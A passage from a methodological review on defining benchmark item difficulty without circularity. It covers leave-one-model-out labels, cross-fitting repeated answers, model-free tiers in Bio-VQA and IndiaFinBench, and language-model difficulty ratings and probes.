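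To compare two models, researchers can leave both models and their families out of the labeling. Both are then scored on the same hard set, which neither has influenced. A leaderboard of 17 models has 136 pairs, but the scores come from stored answers, so the extra computation is trivial. The pairwise results might not form a single ranking, because each pair has its own hard set. Researchers who need one ranking could report scores on the common set alongside the leave-one-model-out scores and treat any difference in order between the two as a warning.

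Leaving a family out of the labels may also make the hard set easier or harder for every model, which complicates the comparison with the original labels. *DistressBench* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a test where three AI judges score how models respond to people in crisis. Eleven of the 25 tested models shared a developer with a judge. Removing a judge changed every model's score because some judges were more lenient than others. For each removal, the researchers used the effect on the 14 models that shared no developer with any judge as a baseline. Against that baseline, no model gained materially from having a judge from its own developer. Researchers could use the same kind of baseline when they leave a family out of difficulty labels.

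### Why stable labels prove little

Researchers often defend their labels by showing that the labels hardly change when one model is removed. In FinExam-10K, the scores from any 16 models correlated with those from all 17 at 0.983 or more. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, did a similar check on 21 tests. They estimated difficulty from 12 models with between 1.7 and 397 billion parameters, then refitted their IRT model without each of the 12 in turn. The Pearson correlation with the original difficulties averaged 0.993 and was lowest, at 0.914, on logic puzzles about the order of three objects.

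These correlations are high partly because the two sets of labels share nearly all their data. If the failures of 12 models were unrelated, the average over all 12 would still correlate with the average over 11 of them at √(11/12) = 0.957. With the weighting used in FinExam-10K, the correlation would be 0.978 when an API model is left out and 0.954 when a local model is. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence by splitting the panel at random into halves of eight and nine models. The halves share no models, so unrelated failures would give a correlation near zero, but the average was 0.821. This doesn't rule out weaknesses shared within a model family, since the seven OpenAI models are usually spread over both halves.

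Removing one model can also matter more than the average suggests. If difficulties are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.914 means about a fifth of the hardest 30 percent of items would change. On the three-object puzzles, most models either solved nearly everything or did very poorly, so the few models in between probably strongly influenced which items looked hard.

Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether 12 models were enough for stable difficulty estimates, and their check suits that purpose. Like the check by Wang and colleagues, it reveals little about weaknesses shared within a model family, because removing one model leaves any others from its family on the panel. The panel includes three Qwen, two GLM and two Llama models.

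*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which researchers removed all of a developer's models at once. They used 122 models from 17 developers and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, and the re-estimated difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.9988. The average developer supplies about 6 percent of the models, so by the formula s ÷ (2 + s), family weakness accounts for about 3 percent of the hard group's hardness. A developer with many more models than average would have a larger effect.

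A correlation over all items can't show whether the remaining family effect changes a particular model's result. Researchers can measure that by scoring the model on two hard sets, one chosen without the model and one chosen without its whole family, and comparing the change in its score with the change for unrelated models. Lin and colleagues already have the answers needed to do this for all seven OpenAI models. Removing them would leave a panel of ten in which all the local models are finance specialists, so the unrelated models are needed to show how much of the change comes from the different mix of models.

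## Splitting a model's repeated answers into two halves

Leave-one-model-out labels need answers from other models. Researchers who have only the evaluated model can use cross-fitting instead. They choose the hard items using some of the model's repeated answers and measure accuracy on those items using the rest, which keeps the model's chance errors from distorting the results.

### Why the same answers cannot do both jobs

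Suppose a model solves every item in a test half the time, so no item is harder for it than any other. Researchers sample eight answers to each item and call an item hard if at most two are correct. There are 256 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. One pattern has no correct answers, 8 have one and 28 have two, so on average 37 out of 256 items (14.5 percent) will count as hard.

Those 37 patterns contain 8 × 1 + 28 × 2 = 64 correct answers out of 37 × 8 = 296, so the model's accuracy is 21.6 percent on the hard items, compared with 54.8 percent on the others. If the model answers the hard items again, its accuracy will be about 50 percent, because only bad luck put them in the hard group. This is regression to the mean, which Makin and Orban de Xivry described in neurons grouped by their earlier activity.

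Scoring the untrained model on the same answers that set the difficulty labels can inflate the Supervision Gap Recovered, the gain from easy training as a share of the gain from hard training. Suppose training on easy items has no effect, so accuracy on the hard group stays at 50 percent, while training on hard items raises it to 60 percent. If the untrained model's score comes from the eight answers that set the labels, it is 21.6 percent, and the measure is (50 − 21.6) ÷ (60 − 21.6) = 0.74. With fresh answers, the untrained model scores 50 percent, and the measure is (50 − 50) ÷ (60 − 50) = 0. Hase and colleagues avoided this error because they used other models to set the labels.

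Noise also causes the false results of double dipping, the use of the same data for selection and testing, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues criticized in brain-scan studies. MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, illustrates this with a simulated brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B. The simulation selects points by how much more they respond to A than to D, which favours points where noise raised the response to A. The same data then show a false but statistically significant difference between A and B. Selecting the points with independent data removes this difference.

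### A design with 48 answers per item

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, applied the split to language models. They studied how a model responds when a tool or a user suggests an answer. A wrong suggestion close to the correct answer could raise accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 percent on problems that a model almost never solved alone, but lower it from 76.3 to 22.4 percent on problems that it usually solved. To find where such suggestions stop helping and start hurting, they needed to know how often each model solved each problem unaided.

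They sampled 48 answers per problem without any suggestion and divided them into two sets of 24. They used the first set to decide whether to include the problem, which required a success rate between 10 and 90 percent, or 3 to 21 correct answers. They used the second set to calculate the problem's position on the difficulty axis, which they call the model's competence on that problem.

Kawada and Kellis explain that using one estimate for both purposes would bias the fitted curve. The model would tend to have been unlucky on problems near the lower boundary and lucky on problems near the upper boundary. This could create false changes of sign, making a suggestion appear to help on some problems and harm on others.

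In the eight-answer example, by symmetry, 37 out of 256 items have six or more correct answers, with an average accuracy of 78.4 percent. Suppose a suggestion has no effect, and researchers compare accuracy with the suggestion to accuracy in the original eight answers. The low-scoring items will seem to gain 28 points and the high-scoring ones will seem to lose 28. The curve will cross zero in the middle, which is the pattern Kawada and Kellis were investigating.

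The second set of answers also corrects the difficulty estimates for problems that passed the filter by luck. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, it has an 11.6 percent chance of getting at least 3 of 24 answers right, which is enough to pass. Such problems that pass have an average success rate of 13.8 percent in the first set and 5 percent in the second.

Such cases were fairly common. On word problems, 13 to 20 percent of the selected items fell outside the 10 to 90 percent range in the second set. Rerunning the analysis with the same 24 answers for both purposes would show how much this affected the curves.

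Kawada and Kellis used the same precaution to study each model's most common wrong answer. They identified it from one half of the samples and measured how strongly the model favoured it in the other half, because the most common answer in a sample often ranks first partly by chance.

### Weaknesses that fresh answers leave in place

Now suppose a test has 800 items that the model solves half the time and 200 that it solves 20 percent of the time. Each of the 200 harder items has a 79.7 percent chance of getting at most two correct answers out of eight. The table shows the expected result.

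| | Items | Accuracy in the eight answers that set the labels | Accuracy in fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard group | 275 | 17.5% | 32.6% |
| Easy group | 725 | 54.1% | 48.3% |
| Gap (percentage points) | | 36.6 | 15.7 |

Fresh answers shrink the gap by more than half. The remaining 15.7 points reflect a lasting difference in how often this model solves the items, but the items may not be hard for other models. If other models solve all 1,000 items equally often, that difference comes entirely from the evaluated model's own weakness, perhaps with an unusual notation. The split removes only noise, so the model's lasting weaknesses, including any inherited from pretraining, affect both sets of answers.

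Taking more samples does not solve this, because less noisy labels identify the model's own weak spots more accurately. Under the invented variances from the opening example, the evaluated model's mean z on the hard group was 0.927 when the labels came from one earlier run, and half of that came from f and u. If the labels average 24 answers, the standard deviation of the label score is √(0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 24) = 0.899, and the mean rises to (0.8 ÷ 0.899) × 1.159 = 1.031. Half still comes from f and u, so the residual dependence grows from 0.464 to 0.516.

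Kawada and Kellis wanted to know how a suggestion affects a particular model on problems that model finds hard, so it made sense for their measure of difficulty to include the model's own weaknesses.

Both halves also share the prompt. When Kawada and Kellis delivered prompts to the models in two technically different ways, the success rates on individual items correlated at 0.905 to 0.972 and differed by about 4 percentage points on average. However, of the items that passed the 10-to-90-percent filter under either method, only 23 to 39 percent passed under both. A small shift can move many items across the filter's boundaries if they lie close to them. Kawada and Kellis therefore used resampled sets of items to repeat every analysis that depended on the filter.

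Splitting the answers to a single prompt cannot reveal this instability. Researchers could instead use some wordings of each question to set the difficulty labels and others to measure accuracy. Failures caused by one wording would then be less likely to affect both the labels and the measured accuracy.

Close agreement between the halves is also weak evidence that a measure is valid. Kawada and Kellis estimated how strongly a model favoured each candidate answer, and the estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.976 to 0.996. They also measured this preference directly, from the probability the model gave to the written answer. This direct measure was only moderately related to what the two halves had in common, with loadings of 0.38 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The halves agreed because they repeated the same procedure, and anything that made its estimates differ from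 the direct measure affected both halves.

### What halving the samples costs

Using only half of the answers makes the difficulty labels less reliable. For a success rate based on n answers,

reliability = V ÷ (V + E ÷ n),

where V is the variance of the true success rates across items and E is the average of p(1 − p), with p the true success rate of an item. If the reliability with all the answers is R, the reliability with half of them is R ÷ (2 − R). This is the Spearman–Brown formula again, applied to answers instead of models.

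The next table gives the reliability for two tests. In the varied test, true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The two-level test, described above, has 800 items at 50 percent and 200 at 20 percent.

| Answers used for the labels | Varied test | Two-level test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 48 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Splitting 48 answers per item into halves makes the difficulty labels only slightly less reliable if the items vary widely in difficulty. If there are only eight answers per item and difficulty varies less, the labels will be mostly noise. The items labeled hard are then not much harder than the rest, so fresh answers will show only a small gap in accuracy between the two groups, which researchers could mistake for good generalization.

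Kawada and Kellis note that noise in the second set flattens the slope of their curves, which makes a real effect harder to detect but does not create a false one. The noise can also move the point where help turns into harm. Suppose the true success rates are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. An estimate from 24 answers then has a reliability of 0.87, and a straight line fitted to these estimates is 13 percent too flat. The line pivots around the average item, at 0.5, so a true crossing at 0.30 would appear at about 0.27. Kawada and Kellis place the crossing for Llama-3.1-8B at about 0.27, but they fitted curves instead of straight lines, so the size of any shift there is uncertain.

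Researchers can recover some of the lost information by swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the results. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) popularized this kind of cross-fitting in econometrics, using it to estimate the effect of a treatment while adjusting for many other variables with machine learning. Their method trains the adjustment model on one part of the data, applies it to another, and then swaps the parts so that every observation contributes to the estimate.

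Splitting the answers into more than two parts makes the labels more reliable, whereas exchanging two halves does not, because each label still rests on half of the answers. With 48 answers in eight groups of six, researchers can label each item from 42 answers, measure accuracy on the other six, and repeat this for each group. On the two-level test, this would raise the reliability of the labels from 0.60 to 0.72. The drawback is that items near the cut-off may be labelled hard in some rounds and easy in others, so there is no single hard set to publish.

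Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. Nine models answered 6,000 arithmetic problems 48 times each, for a total of 2.59 million answers. The filter kept only 890 problems for Llama-3.1-70B and 55 for Gemma-4-31B, which solved nearly all 6,000. Kawada and Kellis added two more collections of problems so that every model had at least 1,500 usable items.

Splitting a model's repeated answers is useful only if they are sampled with some randomness. If the model always chooses its most likely next word (greedy decoding), the answers will be nearly identical. Kawada and Kellis sampled the 48 answers with some randomness but used greedy decoding when they showed the model a suggestion. A model might solve a problem in 30 percent of random samples and still fail it every time under greedy decoding, so it is safer to use the same settings for a difficulty split's labels and results.

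### Cross-fitting over items

Cross-fitting can split the items instead of the answers. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, used it to study a way to reduce the number of labels needed, in which people label the examples whose predictions from a model are least certain. People may also mislabel those examples most often. To simulate such mistakes, Uy needed to score the difficulty of every training example independently of the model under study, a logistic regression.

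The scores came from random forests, each of which combined the predictions of 500 decision trees. Uy used three public datasets with two possible labels each, covering breast tumours, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope.

1. Divide the examples into five parts.
2. Train a forest on four parts and let it estimate the probability p of the positive label for each example in the fifth.
3. Repeat until every example has a p from a forest that did not train on it.
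4. Calculate the difficulty as d = 1 − |2p − 1|. This is 1 when the forest is undecided (p = 0.5) and 0 when it is certain.
5. Freeze the scores before the logistic regression requests any labels.

A flexible model can memorize the label of an odd example and then predict it confidently, which would make the example look easy. Leaving each example out of the training data for the forest that scores it prevents this. Freezing the scores and withholding them from the logistic regression ensures that its failures, whether from its individual weaknesses or from noise, cannot affect which examples count as difficult.

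Uy used the scores to decide where to place artificial label errors, but the same procedure could provide the difficulty labels for splitting a dataset. It would be useful on datasets too small to spare the 1,000 items that Hase and colleagues set aside for their labelling models. With cross-fitting, every item can help train the labelling models and still receive a score from a model that was not trained on it.

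The drawback is that difficulty now depends on the reference model. Uy acknowledges that d measures how close an example is to the forest's decision boundary, which may differ from the logistic regression's. Decision trees divide the data in steps, one feature at a time, while logistic regression separates the two classes with a flat boundary. Some examples that are hard for the forest will therefore be easy for the logistic regression, and vice versa.

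This makes Uy's mixed results hard to interpret. On the breast tumour data, errors concentrated on difficult examples reduced the benefit of the label-saving method by 0.84 to 1.26 percentage points more than random errors did at six of the eight error rates. On the other two datasets, the difference was not statistically significant. Where the errors fall may matter little on those datasets, or the examples that were difficult for the forest may not have been difficult for the logistic regression. Uy lists how well the two models match as a possible explanation, but the experiment cannot test it.

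Another limitation of d as a difficulty label is that it measures the forest's uncertainty, not whether its prediction is right. If the forest gives a positive example a probability of 0.05, it will almost certainly misclassify the example, yet d is only 0.1 and the example counts as easy. Hase and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer, which would put such an example in the hard group. That is usually better for testing generalization, although it also puts mislabeled examples in the hard group.

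## Difficulty tiers computed without running any model: Bio-VQA and annotated reasoning steps

Uy's difficulty scores were independent of the model under study, but they still reflected what was hard for another model. A model-free feature avoids that dependence too, because it can be computed before any model answers a question. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used two such features in Bio-VQA, a benchmark of 1.86 million questions about images of living things. The researchers computed the difficulty tiers from biological taxonomy and the answer key alone, to prevent "the circularity of defining an item as hard simply because models struggle with it".

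### From a lizard to a difficulty tier

The tiers apply to the part of Bio-VQA in which models name an organism. This part has 10,000 images from each of ten groups, such as birds, fish and reptiles. For each image, a model classifies the organism at several taxonomic ranks, from phylum down to species. It also gives the common name twice, once without answer options and once with four.

For the four-option questions, difficulty depends on how closely the wrong options are related to the right one. Rayeed and colleagues illustrate this with *Zootoca vivipara*, a lizard.

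1. The species is six steps below the root of the taxonomic tree, after phylum, class, order, family and genus.
2. The first wrong option belongs to the same family. The two species meet at the family, two steps above *Zootoca vivipara*, so their distance is 2.
3. The second wrong option shares only the class, at a distance of 4. The third comes from another phylum, at a distance of 6.
4. The nearest wrong option sets the tier. A distance of 1 makes the question hard, 2 makes it medium, and 3 or more makes it easy. This question is therefore medium.

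If the first wrong option came from the same genus instead, the distance would be 1. The question would then be hard even if the other two options were distant relatives, because the model would still have to tell two close relatives apart.

Questions without options need a different feature, and Rayeed and colleagues use how common the organism is in TreeOfLife-200M, the image catalogue that supplied the pictures. They rank the possible answers within each group from rarest to most common, then calculate

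p = (questions about rarer answers + ½ × questions about this answer) ÷ (all questions in the group).

An answer is hard if p is below 1/3, medium if it is below 2/3, and easy otherwise. Suppose the question asks for the lizard's family, Lacertidae. If 2,900 of the 10,000 family questions about reptiles concern rarer families and 600 concern Lacertidae (both numbers are invented), p is (2,900 + 300) ÷ 10,000 = 0.32, so the question is hard.

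Some groups have too few possible answers to rank by rarity. All birds belong to the phylum Chordata, for example, so no bird has a rarer phylum than another. When a group has fewer than six possible answers at a taxonomic level, Rayeed and colleagues rank the answers from all ten groups together. Even the combined groups have too few phyla to rank, so phylum questions have no tier.

Every model faces the same hard items, which leave-one-model-out labels cannot guarantee. Adding a model to the benchmark doesn't change the tiers either.

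### Accuracy by tier

Rayeed and colleagues tested 18 general vision-language models with 3.75 to 38.4 billion parameters, and a specialist model, BioCLIP-2, in two configurations. Accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard in all 20 cases. The table shows selected results and the average for the 18 general models, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
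| BioCLIP-2 (choosing from the whole catalogue) | 79.8% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.3% | 42.8% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 60.6% | 42.9% | 29.5% |
| InternVL3-38B | 56.2% | 37.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.9% | 33.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 46.3% | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Molmo2-8B | 43.2% | 24.0% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 24.5% | 12.8% | 2.9% |
| Average of 18 general models | 46.4% | 30.2% | 14.2% |

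These totals mix different kinds of question, which exaggerates the effect of the tiers. Models do best on four-option questions, and most of those seem to be in the easy tier. Over all 20 configurations, accuracy was 67.7 percent on four-option questions, compared with 8.5 percent when models had to produce the common name themselves. The 67.7 percent is consistent with the scores in each tier only if between 68 and 79 percent of the four-option questions are in the easy tier.

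Comparing tiers within each kind of question removes this problem. The next table averages all 20 configurations.

| Question | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 79.6% | 69.1% | 23.3% |
| Order | 78.6% | 60.5% | 29.9% |
| Family | 58.0% | 38.7% | 27.0% |
| Genus | 44.4% | 26.5% | 16.5% |
| Scientific name | 23.6% | 14.8% | 11.6% |
| Second part of the scientific name | 10.1% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
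| Common name, no options | 11.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Common name, four options | 70.5% | 61.8% | 57.3% |

Accuracy falls in the predicted order in every row, which is good evidence for both features. With each kind of question weighted equally, the gap between easy and hard averages 25 points, compared with 31 in the pooled results. The gap is small where models fail nearly every question, which is another case of the floor effect.

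The large drop in the first row may partly reflect a flaw in the scoring, even though the difficulty tiers were computed without running any model. The taxonomy behind the answer key has replaced the class Reptilia with four newer classes, so a model that answers "Reptilia" for a lizard scores zero. Accepting such older names raises overall accuracy on class questions from 57.8 to 65.8 percent. If all the affected questions were in the hard tier, which holds about a third of the items, accuracy in that tier would rise by about 24 points, to 47 percent.

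Rayeed and colleagues conclude that how common a species is in the training data controls how hard it is to classify. But they counted images in the catalogue. Those counts describe the training data for BioCLIP-2, which trained on this catalogue, but nobody outside the developers knows how often each species appeared in the general models' training data. Common organisms may also be easier to classify because they have more distinctive features, or because a model tends to guess a common name when its confidence is low. BioCLIP-2's failures did not influence the tiers, but the tiers measure a likely cause of those failures.

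### Counting reasoning steps in financial regulation

The number of reasoning steps seems at least as natural a measure of difficulty, but it did much worse on another benchmark. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) introduced IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about texts from India's securities regulator and central bank. Pall labelled each question's difficulty when writing it. The 160 easy questions require finding one fact in the text, the 182 medium ones require a calculation or combining several clauses, and the 64 hard ones involve several regulatory documents or complex arithmetic.

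Accuracy fell from easy to medium and again from medium to hard for only three of the twelve models tested. That is hardly better than chance, which would produce this pattern in about two of the twelve if the labels had nothing to do with difficulty, since three scores can come in six possible orders.

The small size of the hard group is part of the reason. At 80 percent accuracy, a score on 64 questions has a standard error of 5 points, which is enough to hide a modest fall in accuracy. The mixture of tasks may also matter. In one task, the model must judge whether two passages from different documents contradict each other, so the questions could easily qualify as hard under Pall's rule. But the answer is "no" for 53 of the 62 questions, so a model that always answered "no" would score 85.5 percent.

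The scoring adds further doubt because the main scores come from matching each answer's text and numbers against a reference, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can count as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the steepest fall, from 83.1 to 68.8 percent. Its overall accuracy was 76.1 percent under this rule but 94.8 percent when another language model judged most of the answers. Gemini is one of the three models whose results seem to support the labels, and it may therefore have had more trouble with the answer format than with the reasoning.

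Pall treated the result as evidence against the labels and did not adjust them afterwards. This was right for anyone who wants to use the labels to evaluate the same models, because moving questions between groups until accuracy fell as expected would have made the twelve models' failures part of the definition of "hard".

### What a weak label costs

Model-free labels keep the evaluated model's failures out, but may have little to do with what models find hard. The invented variances from the opening example give an idea of the cost. Suppose a feature is related only to g, the difficulty that all models share, and has a correlation r with it. The evaluated model's mean z on the hard group is then

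1.159 × r × √0.4 = 0.733 × r.

A perfect feature gives 0.733, the same as labels from an unlimited number of unrelated model families. A feature with a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.37, and one with a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.22. Labels from a single unrelated model gave 0.464, so a feature needs a correlation of about 0.63 to match them. Few of the human measures that Kordi and colleagues compared with their difficulty scores came close to that correlation.

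The residual dependence is zero at every value of r, so a useless feature passes that test. If researchers train a model on IndiaFinBench's easy questions and it does equally well on the hard ones, they may wrongly report perfect generalization, even though the "hard" questions were no harder for the model.

In a study of whether people could supervise a model on problems too difficult for them, the hard questions only have to be hard for people. The model can be equally accurate on easy and hard questions without the difficulty labels being wrong. The labels then need to be checked against people's errors or solving times. IndiaFinBench doesn't help much with this check, because one non-specialist reader answered 60 of its medium and hard questions, getting 80 percent right, but answered no easy ones for comparison.

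### Checking a feature without bringing the circularity back

A claim about what is hard for models requires some check against models' answers. However, trying several features on the evaluated model and keeping the one that best separates its successes from its failures is a form of double dipping, which can make a worthless feature look useful.

Suppose ten features each split 400 questions into random halves, and a model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly. The difference in accuracy between the halves has a standard error of √(2 × 0.16 ÷ 200) = 4 percentage points. The largest of the ten differences in the predicted direction will average about 6 points, even though none of the features is related to difficulty.

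IndiaFinBench reports average accuracy of 91.5 percent on contradictions, 84.0 percent on interpreting rules, 77.8 percent on dates and sequences, and 67.2 percent on numerical questions. The order was largely the same across models. Task type, like the number of steps, can be determined without running a model, and it separates the questions much better. But a researcher who adopted it after seeing these results would be choosing the feature partly by the failures of the models under test.

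A safer procedure uses outside models and separate questions.

1. Write down the candidate features, with their cut-offs and a reason to expect each to matter, before looking at any results from the evaluated model or its relatives.
2. Run several models from other families on half of the questions. They should be about as strong as the evaluated model, so that they neither solve nor fail nearly everything.
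3. Choose the feature that best predicts their failures within each subject and answer format.
4. Check it with different outside models on the other half of the questions.
5. Fix the labels, test the evaluated model, and report its results even if accuracy doesn't fall.

The outside models influence only the choice of feature, not which individual questions count as hard. If all language models share a weakness, the chosen feature might track it, so some dependence could remain. The risk also grows with the number of features. When the choice is between two features, the outside models' particular failures can have little effect on the labels. But a formula that combines hundreds of details of the wording could nearly identify individual questions, and the labels would then differ little from a record of which questions the outside models failed.

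Rayeed and colleagues did not use outside models and checked their tiers on the same 20 configurations they were evaluating. This isn't circular if they chose the features in advance, because the results could not then have influenced the tiers. But they describe the cut-offs once as thirds of the organisms and once as thirds of the questions, and the average accuracies fit the second description. Publishing a single formula before testing would remove any suspicion that the results guided the choice.

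### Which features are really model-free

Taxonomic distance, catalogue counts and the settings of a program that generates problems, such as the size of a graph or the number of digits in a sum, don't depend on any model. Neither does the number of steps in a solution if a person wrote it, but if a language model wrote it, the count partly reflects how that model tends to write solutions. School grade and human solving time don't depend on a model either, but they do depend on people's abilities.

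Another part of Bio-VQA, which shows two photographs and asks whether they are of the same animal, does use an outside model to label difficulty. Rayeed and colleagues chose the hard pairs with DINOv2, an image model that wasn't one of the tested models. They picked photographs of different animals that DINOv2 represents as similar, and photographs of the same animal that it represents as very different. On these pairs, 17 of the 18 general models answered "same" more often for different animals than for the same one.

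Difficulty ratings written by a language model still come from a model, though they can also look model-free because the rating model doesn't attempt the test. The ratings may be wrong about what is hard for people or for other models.

### How well language models rate human difficulty

*What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) compared difficulty ratings from 12 language models with the results of real examinees. The models rated 201 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and 158 from the certifying examination for physician assistants (PANCE) on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the rank correlations between ratings and measured difficulty for six of the models. In the columns marked "with rubric", the models also had a guide that Claude Opus 5 had written after seeing other questions from the same examination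 and their measured difficulties.

| Rating model | USMLE | USMLE with rubric | PANCE | PANCE with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.443 | 0.436 | 0.488 | 0.476 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.394 | 0.352 | 0.421 | 0.391 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.385 | 0.291 | 0.453 | 0.387 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.315 | 0.359 | 0.403 | 0.364 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.134 | 0.267 | 0.317 | 0.272 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.129 | −0.022 | 0.023 | −0.095 |

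Even the best ratings would split questions by difficulty only roughly. If ratings and real difficulties were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.443, about 49 percent of the questions rated in the hardest 30 percent would belong there, compared with 30 percent for random ratings. Text features have done no better on such questions. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier study of 12,038 USMLE questions in which many text features combined reached a correlation of only 0.32.

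The rubric did not improve the ranking overall, and all five commercial models ranked both sets of questions slightly worse with it. It did lead the models to use more of the scale, which often improved agreement when Xiong and colleagues sorted the questions into five bands. For Claude Opus 5 on the USMLE, weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.196 to 0.326. A researcher who takes the top 30 percent of ratings as the hard group needs only the order of the questions, so using more of the scale would not help.

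The rubrics also suggest why counting steps can fail. One PANCE rubric states that the apparent number of reasoning steps should not determine difficulty. Some hard questions need only one uncommon fact, such as that Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, rules out a copper contraceptive device. The USMLE rubrics put more weight on combining several clues, so the number of steps may matter more for USMLE questions. These explanations are a language model's untested hypotheses about the data, but they are consistent with the IndiaFinBench result.

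The same PANCE rubric warns raters not to treat a question as easy just because the fact seems elementary to a language model. This matters when the evaluated model rates its own test, because it may rate a question as easy when it has confidently misunderstood it. Some of its weak spots would then end up in the easy group, which would reverse the usual circularity and make the gap between easy and hard look too small.

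GPT-4o, an older model, did much worse on programming problems. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) asked it to label 1,825 problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. Its label matched the site's 37.75 percent of the time. Always giving the more common of the easy and medium labels would have matched at least 39.4 percent of the time, since the site rates only 385 of the problems as hard and that label must cover at least half of the other 1,440. GPT-4o called 321 of the 385 hard problems easy and only 21 hard.

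Tabib and Deedar compared this with LightGBM, a program based on decision trees, which matched 86 percent of the labels. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4o because they removed numerical information, such as input limits, from the descriptions it read. LightGBM had those numbers and also the acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that succeed. Because the acceptance rate measures how people did on the problem, the 86 percent is weak evidence of how well anyone could predict difficulty from the problem alone.

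GPT-4o's labels were also inconsistent. When Tabib and Deedar asked it to write 385 new hard problems and later to label them, it labeled 384 of them medium. A researcher who used such a model both to generate and to label test problems would have almost none labeled hard.

Ratings may work better in other subjects. Xiong and colleagues cite Razavi and Powers (2026), who had a language model rate school mathematics and reading questions on features chosen with experts. A statistical model trained on those ratings predicted measured difficulty with correlations of up to 0.87. Ratings therefore need checking on the kind of question researchers plan to use.

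### Human difficulty inside language models

Language models can contain information about difficulty that their ratings don't reflect. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on the internal activations of 60 language models, using mathematics and programming problems from the benchmark by Ding and colleagues. On competition mathematics, the probes' predictions correlated at about 0.88 with human-labelled difficulty, and larger models generally gave better results. Difficulty labels derived from language models' performance were much harder to predict, and larger models helped little.

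*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) gives similar evidence. A probe trained on the annotated difficulty levels of DeepMath, a collection of olympiad-style problems, separated those levels on new problems and placed GSM8K's school problems lower on the scale. The two collections also differ in style and topic, so the lower placement may reflect those differences as well as difficulty.

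Lugoloobi and Russell then tracked the probes while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, again with GRPO. As the model's test score rose, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate, while the probe for model-derived difficulty became less accurate. They conclude that human labels provide a stable signal, while labels based on models' performance become misaligned as models improve.

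This fits the evidence that labels from older models can go out of date, but it supports human labels less than it seems to. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, even if neither affects the other. The result also comes from only one small model. The two kinds of label probably covered different problems too. The benchmark by Ding and colleagues has human labels for competition mathematics and model labels for GSM8K, so some of the difference may come from the problems themselves.

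A high correlation also shows only that the activations contain information about human difficulty, not that this difficulty makes the model fail. The activations could encode that a problem comes from the end of a competition paper, where the hardest problems usually are, even if the model can solve it. Before using human labels to define a hard group, researchers would need to check that outside models do worse on the problems people find hard.
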